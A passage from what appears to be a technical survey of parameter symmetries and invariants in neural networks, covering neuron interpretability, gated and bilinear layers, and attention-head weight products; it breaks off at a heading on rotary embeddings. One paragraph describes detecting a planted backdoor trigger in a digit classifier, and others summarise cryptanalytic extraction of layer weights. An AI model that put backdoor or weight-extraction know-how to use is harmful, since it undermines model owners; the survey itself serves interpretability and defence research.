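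*Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) uses these symmetries to stitch two models together without training a connecting layer. It describes each vector by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference vectors. These similarities do not depend on the order of the coordinates, and standardising each coordinate over a batch beforehand removes the arbitrary scales. This improved stitching between language models for different languages.

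In the experiment closest to the theorem, Godfrey and colleagues counted interpretable channels. For each channel, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and compared them with regions that people had labelled with objects, textures, colours and scenes. A channel counted as interpretable if the overlap with some label was more than 4 percent of the two regions' combined area. They then rotated the channels by increasing amounts towards a random rotation and counted again.

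In a standard ResNet-50 image classifier, the share of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a version trained without the ReLU on the output of each residual block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. Both of these models detected far fewer concepts before rotation. This pattern fits the idea that activation functions make the neuron axes meaningful, but the share also tended to rise with rotation inside the residual blocks, which does not fit. The threshold for counting a unit as interpretable is also low, and all of these networks classify images.

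### Single neurons in language models

Early results for language models were discouraging. Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that break activations into a larger set of directions.

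In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and his team counted each sign as a separate "neuron pole". In preliminary audits, they estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons that began responding to related text. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

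Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the weakest activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks it is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

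More systematic studies support a weaker version of the essay's claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. The Goodfire team's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026), tests written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Text written from the descriptions could also make neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles.

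They also found that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models. The share of neurons needed per token fell with size, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so the larger model has more neurons to interpret for each token.

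Both measurements have a flaw if they rank neurons by activation alone. The gated layers in these models have a rescaling freedom similar to ReLU's, so rescaling can make any neuron's activation arbitrarily large or small without changing the model's output. This can change which neurons count as weak. Multiplying each activation by the norm of the neuron's output weights would remove the problem.

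In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it adds "John" in both cases. The 1 percent figure therefore supports a narrower claim than Cammarata's 90 percent. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

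Single neurons can be readable, but they aren't the best units for every purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

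## Gated and bilinear layers

Most current language models use a gated feedforward block, in which two matrices read from the residual stream instead of one. The most common version is SwiGLU:

(SiLU(x̂ W_gate) ⊙ x̂ W_up) W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced it along with several relatives, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Each hidden unit has a gate vector p (a column of W_gate), an up vector q (a column of W_up) and an output vector u (a row of W_down). It adds SiLU(x̂p)(x̂q)u to the stream.

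### One free factor per gated unit

Since x̂q appears in this expression only as a factor, replacing q by cq and u by u/c leaves the unit's contribution unchanged for any nonzero c, including negative values. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes this for all units at once by replacing W_up with W_up S and W_down with S^-1 W_down, where S is any invertible diagonal matrix. If the up projection has a bias, it is multiplied by S too.

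For example, suppose a unit has gate weights p = (1, 0), linear weights q = (3, 4) and output weights u = (2, −1). On the input x̂ = (2, 1), SiLU(x̂p) = SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76 and x̂q = 10, so the activation is about 17.6 and the unit adds about (35.2, −17.6). Multiplying q by c = −2 and dividing u by c gives q = (−6, −8) and u = (−1, 0.5). The activation becomes about −35.2, but the unit's contribution stays the same.

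The gate vector has no such freedom because no later factor can undo a rescaling of the activation function's input, as is also true of an ungated SiLU neuron. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a SwiGLU block therefore has as many free factors as a ReLU block of the same width, but in a different pair of matrices. Reordering the units the same way in all three matrices also leaves the block's output unchanged, though *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that the units cannot be rotated into each other.

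The gate vector p and the outer product qu, a d×d matrix, are invariant and together describe a unit completely. In the example, qu has rows (6, −3) and (8, −4) for both settings. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) gives the same invariants, up to the order of the units, after folding the RMSNorm gain into W_gate and W_up.

The sign of c is free, and a negative c swaps which of a neuron's two poles is called positive. The poles, which Cammarata's team counted separately, are still well defined as a pair. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts gated neurons into six classes according to which of their three vectors are parallel or perpendicular. The cosine between q and u does not depend on c, but a negative c reverses the signs of the cosines between p and q and between p and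 u. Of those two cosines, only the magnitudes and the product are invariant.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recovered these invariants from a layer's outputs alone. They fed chosen inputs to single layers taken out of real models and estimated second derivatives from the outputs. The output curves along p because of the SiLU but is only linear in x̂q, which lets them find the gate directions. For six Qwen layers run in high precision, the recovered layers had median errors below one part in 100,000 on new inputs.

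The outputs contain no information about the scale c, so when Shi and Fu tried to recover the stored weights, they chose the scale at which the recovered numbers needed the least rounding to fit the model's storage format. This left the overall sign and factors of two ambiguous. In lower-precision tests, the method never reproduced all the stored weights.

### ReGLU and bilinear units

Replacing SiLU with ReLU gives ReGLU, whose gate can also be rescaled. Multiplying p by a positive a and q by a nonzero c, and dividing u by ac, leaves the output unchanged. The invariants are the direction p/‖p‖ and the matrix ‖p‖qu.

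Removing the activation function gives a bilinear layer, in which each unit adds (x̂p)(x̂q)u. Here a can also be negative, and p and q can be swapped because they have the same role.

| Layer | One unit adds | Freedom within a unit |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | GELU(x̂w)u | none |
| ReLU | ReLU(x̂w)u | one positive factor |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | SiLU(x̂p)(x̂q)u, or the same with GELU | one nonzero factor |
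| ReGLU | ReLU(x̂p)(x̂q)u | one positive and one nonzero factor |
| Bilinear | (x̂p)(x̂q)u | two nonzero factors, and a swap of p and q |

Bilinear layers are rare in deployed models, but every SwiGLU layer without biases contains one. Because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, adding the layer's outputs for x̂ and −x̂ gives exactly Σ (x̂p)(x̂q)u, summed over the units. Shi and Fu use this sum to find the sign of each gate vector, which does not affect the difference between the two outputs.

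### The interaction tensor

A bilinear layer's output is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. The weights form a three-way array, the interaction tensor:

B_abk = Σ_units ½(p_a q_b + q_a p_b) u_k

Output k is then Σ_ab x̂_a x̂_b B_abk. Averaging over the two orders of p and q makes the tensor B symmetric in a and b. Without the average, swapping p and q in one unit would change B but not the function, since x̂_a x̂_b = x̂_b x̂_a. The same formula covers input-side biases if a constant 1 is appended to the input vector.

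Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that the symmetric tensor B and the function f determine each other. For two inputs s and t, f(s + t) − f(s) − f(t) equals twice B applied to s and t, so choosing coordinate vectors for s and t gives the entries of B. Any two bilinear layers that compute the same function must therefore have the same B, which is a stronger property than invariance under the known symmetries.

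The tensor may not determine the units. Suppose one unit adds x_1²u and another adds −x_2²u. Because x_1² − x_2² = (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2), a single unit with input vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and output vector u computes the same sum. Both sets of units give the same tensor, but no rescaling, swap or reordering turns one set into the other.

This example works because both units write in the same direction. With a single output, the tensor is a symmetric matrix, and *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes that a matrix splits uniquely into rank-one pieces only if the matrix has rank one or the pieces must meet a strong condition such as orthogonality. Several outputs constrain the split further because the same units must produce all of them. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) reports a theorem that the split is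 unique, up to the rescalings, swaps and reordering, if no two output vectors are parallel and all the input vectors, two per unit, are linearly independent.

Independence requires at least twice as many input coordinates as units. The small language model discussed below has d = 512, which allows at most 256 units, but it has 2,048.

Kruskal's theorem allows more units but covers a different case. It concerns sums of terms a⊗b⊗c, arrays whose entries are products of one entry from each vector. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest k for which every k of them are linearly independent. In the form given by *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026), a sum of r terms splits uniquely if

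2r ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c − 2,

where the three numbers on the right are the Kruskal ranks of the a, b and c vectors. A bilinear unit gives p⊗q⊗u before symmetrisation, but the function determines only the symmetrised sum, so the theorem does not apply directly. It does apply to units with p = q, which square their input. For these, with generic weights and d outputs, it guarantees uniqueness up to 1.5d − 1 units, or 767 when d = 512. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, obtain the same bound and extend such results to deep networks.

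These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) says of Kruskal's, so failing them does not show that the split is ambiguous. Counting parameters does not rule out uniqueness either, since the 2,048 units have about 3 million parameters after removing the free factors, far fewer than the tensor's roughly 67 million independent entries. The function always determines the tensor, but at the usual widths these theorems leave open whether it also determines the units.

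### Eigenvectors for a chosen output

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the units and analyse the tensor. They choose an output direction v, such as the one that raises the logit for a particular class, and combine the tensor's output slices into one symmetric d×d matrix:

Q = Σ_units (uv) · ½(pq^T + qp^T)

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular unit eigenvectors e_i, so the layer's output along v is

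x̂Qx̂^T = Σ_i λ_i (x̂e_i)².

The eigenvectors contribute separately, with no cross terms. For example, a unit with input vectors p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1) and uv = 2 has output 2x_1x_2. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the decomposition is ½(x_1 + x_2)² − ½(x_1 − x_2)². Neither eigenvector is p or q. Requiring the eigenvectors to be orthogonal makes the decomposition unique, except for the sign of each eigenvector and the choice of eigenvectors when eigenvalues are equal.

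Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. Only a few eigenvalues per class were large. The leading eigenvectors for digits looked like strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In models trained without added noise, the top eigenvectors showed overfitting to stray pixels near the edge of the image. The team also used eigenvectors to design patterns that caused more misclassifications when added to images than scrambled versions did.

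The evidence from language models is more limited. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses sentiment after words like "not". It had two prominent eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and predictions from their two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the relevant sparse-autoencoder feature. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. Across many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, most correlations between two-eigenvector predictions and actual activations exceeded 0.75, counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

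That result depends heavily on the sparse autoencoder used to choose the output directions. Training the autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed the reconstruction error. In deep models, the method therefore still needs data to choose which outputs to study, although the decomposition itself uses only weights. An eigenvector also may not have a single meaning, and requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular may fit poorly when many of them matter.

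Bilinear layers seem to raise the loss only slightly at small scale. On the stories, a bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, while a SwiGLU model reached 1.321 after the same number of passes through the data and 1.336 after the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually replacing SiLU with x/2 during fine-tuning. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

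### Rotating or rescaling the input

If the input coordinates are rotated, so that x̂ becomes x̂R and the weights change to compensate, Q becomes R^T QR. The eigenvalues stay the same, and the eigenvectors are covariant, meaning they rotate with the input. Each x̂e_i therefore keeps its value, and it doesn't matter which rotated version of a model one analyses.

Rescaling is different. If x̂ becomes x̂D, with D diagonal, Q becomes D^-1 QD^-1, which generally has other eigenvalues and eigenvectors that correspond to other functions of the input. Doubling the first coordinate in the example above turns the decomposition of 2x_1x_2 into

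¼(2x_1 + x_2)² − ¼(2x_1 − x_2)²,

written in the original coordinates. Both decompositions are exact, but one has x_1 + x_2 as a component and the other has 2x_1 + x_2. Only the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues are sure to survive.

Folding the RMSNorm gain into the layer's weights rescales the input and can change the eigenvectors, so anyone reporting eigenvectors should say whether they folded the gain in first. The same issue affects the image models, which consist of an embedding W_E, a bilinear layer and a classification head. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the embedding and the bilinear layer leaves the model's output unchanged, but it can change the eigenvectors of Q, even after they are projected back to pixels. The matrix W_E Q W_E^T acts on pixels directly, so its eigenvectors don't depend on this choice. The agreement between training runs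 suggests that training arrives at similar scales, so the effect on the published pictures may be small.

### Work since 2024

Two later papers use the same decomposition for other purposes. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) fits quadratic approximations to ordinary feedforward blocks so that the eigenvector method can be applied, though the results then describe the approximation rather than the original block. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) uses the eigenvectors as a basis for separating the parts of a learned computation. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) decomposes a language model's activations with quadratic features. The individual features were inconsistent, but the input subspace they covered was stable, as one would expect if the features are less well determined than the subspace.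 Even so, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls interpretability one of the least developed uses of tensors in the field.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare models using tensor similarity, the cosine between the models' symmetrised tensors. For single layers, it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. They tested it on a classifier of house-number digits trained to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. They scored each measure by the average similarity among checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, comparing raw weights scored 0.15, and tensor similarity scored 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, so comparing outputs worked better than tensor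 similarity for someone who already knew the trigger.

The method needs models built entirely from such multiplications, which excludes SwiGLU and softmax attention. The full tensor of a deep model is also too large to symmetrise, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately, which can hide the fact that two networks compute the same function. For example, one two-layer network might compute x_1² and x_2² and then multiply them, while another computes x_1x_2 and then squares it. Both output x_1²x_2², but the inner product of their layer-by-layer symmetrised tensors is zero.

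## What stays fixed inside an attention head

An attention head has far more gauge freedom than a neuron. There is no activation function between W_Q and W_K, or between W_V and W_O, so any invertible k×k matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the two weights in each pair without changing the head's output. With k = 64, each inserted matrix has 4,096 entries. Only the products W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O stay the same.

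### Queries and keys

For any invertible k×k matrix U, replacing W_Q by W_Q U and W_K by W_K U^-T preserves every attention score, because U and U^-1 cancel in the dot product. In the following example, d = k = 2, and U has rows (2, 1) and (3, 2). The query comes from the input (1, 1) and the key from the input (1, 0). The scores omit the division by √k.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) | rows (2, 1) and (5, 3) |
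| W_K | rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) | rows (3, −4) and (−1, 2) |
| Query | (2, 1) | (7, 4) |
| Key | (2, 1) | (3, −4) |
| Score | 4 + 1 = 5 | 21 − 16 = 5 |
| W_Q W_K^T | rows (2, 0) and (3, 1) | rows (2, 0) and (3, 1) |

After the change, the raw matrices look unrelated to the original ones. The query and key go from identical to nearly perpendicular, the second coordinate's contribution to the score goes from 1 to −16, and the norm of W_Q rises from about 1.7 to 6.2.

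Kim also gives the converse, that if two settings have full-rank factors and the same product, exactly one U turns one setting into the other. The columns of both versions of W_Q span the same k-dimensional space, so a unique U converts one set into the other. The equality of the products then determines the change in W_K. Any quantity that is the same for every choice of U can therefore be computed from the QK product alone.

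### Values and outputs

Replacing W_V with W_V M and W_O with M^-1 W_O also preserves the head's output for any invertible matrix M. M can be chosen independently of U, and each head can have its own U and M.

Neither matrix can mix coordinates from different heads, because each head averages its values with its own attention weights. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) points out that an earlier graph encoding of transformers allowed coordinates to move between heads, which changes the function. It also ruled out reordering the value coordinates independently of the queries and keys, even though this reordering leaves the function unchanged.

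Statements about single value coordinates depend on the arbitrary choice of M. Suppose W_V and W_O are both the 2×2 identity, so the head copies its input exactly. Deleting the first value coordinate removes the first input coordinate, so the input (1, 0) produces (0, 0). Now let M be the matrix used as U above. The head still copies exactly, but deleting its first value coordinate leaves a map with rows (−3, 2) and (−6, 4), so the input (1, 0) produces (−3, 2).

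One coordinate's contribution to the product W_V W_O is its column of W_V times its row of W_O. Kim proves that, by choosing M, one can give this contribution any Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) at or above the product's smallest nonzero singular value, with no upper limit. A claim about what "value coordinate 17" does therefore applies only to one stored copy of the weights.

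These and the reordering of whole heads are the only symmetries of standard attention without biases. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) uses this result to design networks that take transformer weights as input. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) states one of the conditions for the result, that no two heads have the same QK product. Two heads with the same QK product would attend identically, so only the sum of their OV products would affect the output.

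### Biases

GPT-2 and many other older models add biases to the queries, keys and values. Before division by √k, the score is then

x̂_i W_Q W_K^T x̂_j^T + b_Q W_K^T x̂_j^T + x̂_i W_Q b_K^T + b_Q b_K^T.

The last two terms do not depend on j, so they cancel in the softmax. The key bias b_K appears only in those two terms, so one can set it to zero. Kozyra and Bronstein list arbitrary shifts of the key bias among the symmetries their permutation-based method leaves out.

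The query bias does affect attention. Its term b_Q W_K^T x̂_j^T adds the same amount to token j's score for every query, and the vector b_Q W_K^T does not depend on U. In a model with rotary embeddings, the key bias also affects attention, because its effect varies with the distance between the tokens.

The key bias can shift all of a query's scores equally by any amount, so the head's function determines only the differences between scores for the same query. Elhage and colleagues encountered this problem when they read QK weights directly. They warn that the weights are not comparable between queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

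The value bias can move to the output bias. Because the attention weights sum to one,

Σ_j α_ij (x̂_j W_V + b_V) W_O = Σ_j α_ij x̂_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O.

Adding b_V W_O to the output bias b_O and setting b_V to zero leaves the block's output unchanged. All the heads in a layer share b_O, so the function determines only the sum of b_O and every head's b_V W_O, and how much of that sum is assigned to a particular head is arbitrary. Anyone measuring a head's effect on a logit should first move the value biases into b_O.

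These arguments assume an ordinary softmax. Some models add a learned constant to its denominator so that a head can attend to almost nothing. Adding the same number to every score then changes the attention weights, and those weights sum to less than one, so neither bias drops out in this way.

### The part of the product that LayerNorm hides

LayerNorm adds another redundancy because it subtracts the mean. Let n be the normalised vector before the gain and bias, so its entries sum to zero. If we fold the gain into W_Q, by multiplying each row by its coordinate's gain, and fold LayerNorm's bias into b_Q, the query is nW_Q + b_Q. Adding the same row vector r to every row of W_Q then leaves the query unchanged, because the change is r times the sum of n's entries, which is zero. The same is true of W_K and W_V.

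The folded QK product therefore acts only on pairs of vectors whose entries sum to zero. Subtracting each entry's row mean and column mean, then adding back the overall mean, leaves the part of the product that affects the attention scores. The product in the example has rows (2, 0) and (3, 1), row means 1 and 2, column means 2.5 and 0.5, and an overall mean of 1.5, so every entry becomes zero after centring. With only two coordinates, LayerNorm (with gain one and no bias) can produce only (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all the scores between those vectors are zero. The head would therefore spread its attention evenly over all tokens, even though the original product has eigenvalues 2 and 1.

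In a real model, centring removes only one dimension out of hundreds or thousands on each side. That dimension could still have a large singular value, so it is worth removing before computing any summary of the product. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so it does not remove this dimension.

### What can be read from the weights

The product's rank is at most k and counts the independent directions that the head can use. Its singular value decomposition goes further and writes the score as

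Σ_a σ_a (x̂_i l_a)(x̂_j r_a),

where σ_a is a singular value and l_a and r_a are its two unit vectors. Each term matches one direction in the query's token with one direction in the key's token. If the singular values are distinct, the pairs are unique except for a shared sign. The same decomposition of W_V W_O pairs each direction the head takes from a token with the direction it adds to the stream.

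Eigenvalues make more sense for the OV product than for the QK product. The OV product turns one residual stream vector into another, and a positive real eigenvalue means that the head returns some direction with its sign unchanged. The QK product turns two vectors into a number, and its eigenvalues are invariant under rotations of the residual stream but not under rescalings of individual coordinates.

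As with bilinear layers, all these summaries depend on whether one has folded in the normalisation gain. The choice of U or M has no effect on them.

Some properties of single matrices are also invariant. The columns of W_Q and W_Q U span the same subspace, so the set of residual stream directions that have no effect on the query does not depend on U. The corresponding subspaces for W_K, W_V and W_O are also invariant. The norm, singular values and individual columns of W_Q can change with U.

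The norm may instead reflect how the model was trained. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the matrix W_Q^T W_Q − W_K^T W_K stays constant under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The difference between the squared norms of W_Q and W_K would then be set entirely at initialisation. Real training only approximates gradient flow. Nguyen and Montúfar found that in a language model trained by stochastic gradient descent, these quantities could stay roughly constant while the loss fell, but those for some groups of weights drifted during long runs.

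### Copying and induction

The practice of reading heads through these products comes largely from Elhage and colleagues. They trained small models that had attention layers but no feedforward blocks, and multiplied each head's products by the embedding and unembedding matrices:

W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T and W_E W_V W_O W_U.

Both matrices have one row and one column for every vocabulary entry. In a one-layer model, ignoring position and normalisation, the first gives the attention score between any two tokens. The second gives the effect on each logit of attending to a given token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries.

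Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, so that attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. The matrices also explained a type of mistake. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to predict both "in mind" and "at bay" must also raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind". The head cannot treat these combinations separately because its attention depends on "keep" and the current word, but its prediction depends only on "keep".

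Copying can be detected automatically from the eigenvalues of the second matrix. If most of them are positive, the head tends to map combinations of tokens to increases in the same combinations. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, which agreed with an inspection of the largest entries.

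The calculation takes little compute because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Moving W_V from the front of the product to the back gives W_O W_U W_E W_V, which is only k×k. Changing M multiplies this matrix by M^-1 on the left and M on the right, which does not change its eigenvalues.

Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but do not prove it. A matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases, which can arise when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. They also found that the diagonal entries were mostly positive, but did not settle on one definition of copying.

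They used products again to study how heads in different layers work together. Write A for the OV product of an earlier head and B for the QK product of a later one. The K-composition score measures how strongly the earlier head's output can influence the later head's keys:

‖BA^T‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖)

with Frobenius norms throughout. The corresponding scores for queries and values use AB, and A times the later head's OV product. They subtracted the amount expected from random matrices. U and M cancel in every one of these scores.

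In a two-layer model, the scores picked out a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token and several second-layer heads that use its output in their keys. The second-layer heads are induction heads. They match the current token to an earlier occurrence, attend to the token after it and copy that token. They attended to the right positions even on random token sequences repeated three times, and had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying.

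The published composition diagram was wrong because the team's software, to save time, had moved a factor from one end of the product to the other before taking the Frobenius norm. That is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm, and it makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates. In the 2×2 example, ‖W_K^T W_Q‖ is 3. Multiplying the first query coordinate by 10 and dividing the first key coordinate by 10 raises it to about 20, while ‖W_Q W_K^T‖ stays at √14. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head and added others, including links between two of the induction heads and a head that attends to the last several tokens.

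### Later analyses of heads

The copying score is still used as a quick filter. The LessWrong post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* computes a version of it for a model with 24 heads. In this version, large complex eigenvalues pull the score towards zero. One head scored 0.615 and the next highest 0.35. Neither the score nor the eigenvectors showed what the top head copied. The norms of the embedding and unembedding vectors dominated the eigenvector readings, and each eigenvector mixed too many tokens to correct for those norms.

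*Beyond Components*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, uses singular directions to look for several functions within one head. It studies tasks such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Earlier work had found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. The singular directions suggest that such a head has several overlapping subfunctions, though some directions remain hard to interpret.

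Singular vectors of W_V W_O are a sound basis for this kind of work because no choice of M can change them, whereas M can change the singular vectors of W_V alone by stretching some value coordinates more than others. Even so, the directions may not match the head's real subfunctions, because the decomposition forces them to be perpendicular and the subfunctions might not be. Evidence that a direction has a function has to come from the model's behaviour on the task.

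### Grouped, normalised and compressed attention

Newer designs share, normalise or compress parts of the head, and each design has a different group of symmetries. The table omits position rotations and the reordering of whole heads.

| Design | Queries and keys | Values and output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | any invertible k×k matrix per head | any invertible k×k matrix per head |
| Grouped-query | one invertible k×k matrix per shared key head | one invertible k×k matrix per shared value head |
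| Query-key normalisation | order and signs of coordinates, separate scales for W_Q and W_K, factors between gains | as without normalisation |
| Compressed latent | any invertible k×k matrix per head, and a rotation and scale of the shared latent vector | any invertible k×k matrix per head, with the same rotation of the latent vector |

*HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern language models. Several query heads share one key head and one value head, which reduces the memory needed to generate text. If the shared W_K becomes W_K U^-T, every W_Q in the group must become W_Q U. If the shared W_V becomes W_V M, every W_O in the group must become M^-1 W_O. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads has 8 free pairs (U, M) instead of 32. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, near any setting with full-rank matrices and distinct QK products, no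 other changes preserve the function.

Sharing also makes some comparisons between heads' queries meaningful. In standard attention, each head has its own U, so whether two heads produce the same query vector for a token is arbitrary. Within a group, one U applies to all the queries, so if one head's query is twice another's in one setting of the weights, it is twice the other in every equivalent setting. The angle between two queries is still arbitrary, because U can stretch the space.

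Query-key normalisation, which Qwen 3 uses, applies RMSNorm to each query and key before the dot product, with a learned gain for each coordinate. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the query gain times the key gain. Leaving out biases and position, the score is

√k · x̂_i W_Q D W_K^T x̂_j^T / (‖x̂_i W_Q‖ ‖x̂_j W_K‖).

A general U now changes the score, because it changes the lengths in the denominator. In the 2×2 example, the cosine between the query and the key falls from 1 to about 0.12. To keep the lengths in proportion, a matrix must be a rotation or reflection, possibly scaled by a constant. The gains restrict it further because D must stay diagonal. If all the entries of D were equal, any rotation applied to both the queries and the keys would preserve the score. When the entries differ in magnitude, as they generally do after training, the only changes still allowed are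 reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. If all the heads in a layer share the same gains, the reordering must be the same in every head.

The normalisation adds two freedoms. The first is to move factors between the query gains and the key gains, since only D affects the score. The second is to multiply W_Q by a positive number without changing W_K. This is exact only if one ignores the small constant that RMSNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero, which is partly why Kim leaves normalisation symmetries out of the audit.

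Unlike in standard attention, the QK product therefore doesn't determine the scores in these models, because the query and key lengths also depend on W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T. A key bias added before the normalisation doesn't cancel either, since it changes the key's direction. Individual query coordinates are now well defined up to order, sign and scale, though rotating two coordinates with nearly equal entries in D into each other still has little effect.

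Compressed latent attention, introduced with DeepSeek-V2, stores a short latent vector c_j = RMSNorm(x̂_j W_C) for each token j, where W_C is a d×r matrix. Each head multiplies c_j by its own matrices W_UK and W_UV to get a key and a value. Inside each head, the freedoms of standard attention remain, with W_UK in place of W_K and W_UV in place of W_V.

The latent vector has a further freedom that all its heads share. Once the RMSNorm gain is folded into W_UK and W_UV, W_C can be replaced by W_C R, where R is a rotation or reflection of the r coordinates, if W_UK and W_UV are replaced by R^T W_UK and R^T W_UV in every head. A general invertible matrix would not work because it would change the length that RMSNorm divides by. Multiplying W_C by a positive constant has no effect, apart from that of the same small constant in RMSNorm. For analysis, the natural replacements for the two products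 are W_Q W_UK^T W_C^T and W_C W_UV W_O, which are again d×d and do not depend on U, M or R. Computing actual scores and outputs from them also requires dividing by ‖x̂_j W_C‖ for each token.

Real versions also have a separate set of key coordinates, shared by all the heads, that carries the rotary position information, and some models compress the queries through a separate latent vector. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes a grouped version that splits the latent vector into g separately normalised pieces, each used by only one group of heads. A rotation can then mix coordinates only within a piece. With a total latent width of 512 and two groups, for example, the freedom falls from rotations of 512 coordinates to two separate rotations of 256.

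## How rotary position embeddings shrink the freedom

Most popular large language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. This rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so most of the matrices U that cancel in a head without RoPE no longer do. The ones that still cancel can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates together.

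### One coordinate pair

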